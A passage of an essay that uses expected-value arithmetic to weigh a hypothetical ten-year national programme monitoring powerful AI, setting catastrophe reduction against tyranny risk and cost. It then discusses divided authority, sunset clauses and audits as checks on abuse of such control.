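A hypothetical country of 100 million people is considering a ten-year programme to monitor all use of powerful AI. The catastrophe it wants to prevent would kill 10 million people. The programme is expected to lower the chance of that catastrophe over the decade from 2 percent to 1 percent, so r is 0.01 and the benefit is equivalent to saving 100,000 lives.

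Suppose the programme also raises the chance of tyranny by half a percentage point, and that people consider tyranny half as bad as the catastrophe, equivalent to 5 million deaths. The expected harm from tyranny is then equivalent to 25,000 deaths. If the money and lost privacy amount to $200 per person per year, the programme costs $200 billion over the decade. A government that spends up to $10 million to prevent one death would treat this as equivalent to 20,000 deaths. The harms total 45,000 deaths, less than the benefit of 100,000, so the programme is justified.

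Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Benefit | Harm from tyranny | Everyday cost | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | Yes |
| Catastrophe risk falls by 0.4 points instead of 1 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Tyranny risk rises by 2 points instead of 0.5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | No |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe instead of half | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | No |
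| Catastrophe would kill 50 million instead of 10 million | 500,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | Yes |

With the original figures, the programme is no longer justified if it raises the risk of tyranny by more than 1.6 points over ten years. Nobody can estimate the increase precisely enough to say whether it is 0.5 or 2. There are plenty of past coups and failed democracies to learn from, but none of those countries had AI that could replace soldiers or read every message. The programme's effect on the risk of catastrophe is just as uncertain.

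In the last row, a bigger catastrophe is enough to justify control. But if a tyranny backed by AI could last for thousands of years, opponents of control could make T large enough to reject almost any control. Since both sides can win the argument by assuming a bigger disaster, it is more useful to argue about r and a, both of which the design of a programme can change.

### Dividing, limiting and auditing control

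Supporters of stronger control reply that one person doesn't have to hold it. Suppose the monitoring programme in the example would add two points of tyranny risk if a single office ran it, enough to make it unjustified. If the law required both a court and a committee of opposition legislators to approve any new use, and each independently blocked half of all abuses, the added risk would fall to 0.5 points and the programme would be justified again.

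Divided control may also be slower. A plot could succeed while the court was still considering a request to investigate it. If such delays meant that the programme reduced catastrophe risk by less than 0.45 points instead of 1, it would again do more harm than good. The government could reduce the delay by letting officials act alone for a day or two in an emergency, with an automatic review afterwards.

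The calculation also assumes that the court and the committee are independent. A leader who appoints the judges and intimidates the legislators has in effect only one body to persuade, and the added risk returns towards two points. Dividing control therefore works best in countries with strong institutions, where the danger of tyranny was smaller to begin with. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect this, since a new state power is safest where society is already strong enough to check it.

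Time limits address Hammond's point that emergency measures outlast the emergency. A law can end a power after two years unless the legislature votes to renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again, though they often succeed. The Patriot Act of 2001 expanded the American government's power to demand business records. Congress set the expansion to expire at the end of 2005, but extended it several times and let it lapse only in 2020. When a surveillance power does expire, the cameras, databases and trained models remain. Unless the law requires the government to delete or dismantle them, a later leader can switch the system back on.

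Audits can reveal abuse that divided authority and time limits fail to prevent. Auditors need access to classified uses, which Anthropic, as a supplier, did not have. Inspectors general or legislators with security clearance could have that access. They would also need a complete record of the orders leaders give AI systems. In an ordinary bureaucracy, officials who receive an illegal order can keep a copy and testify about it later. An AI system can also keep a copy, as long as the person who gave the order cannot delete it.
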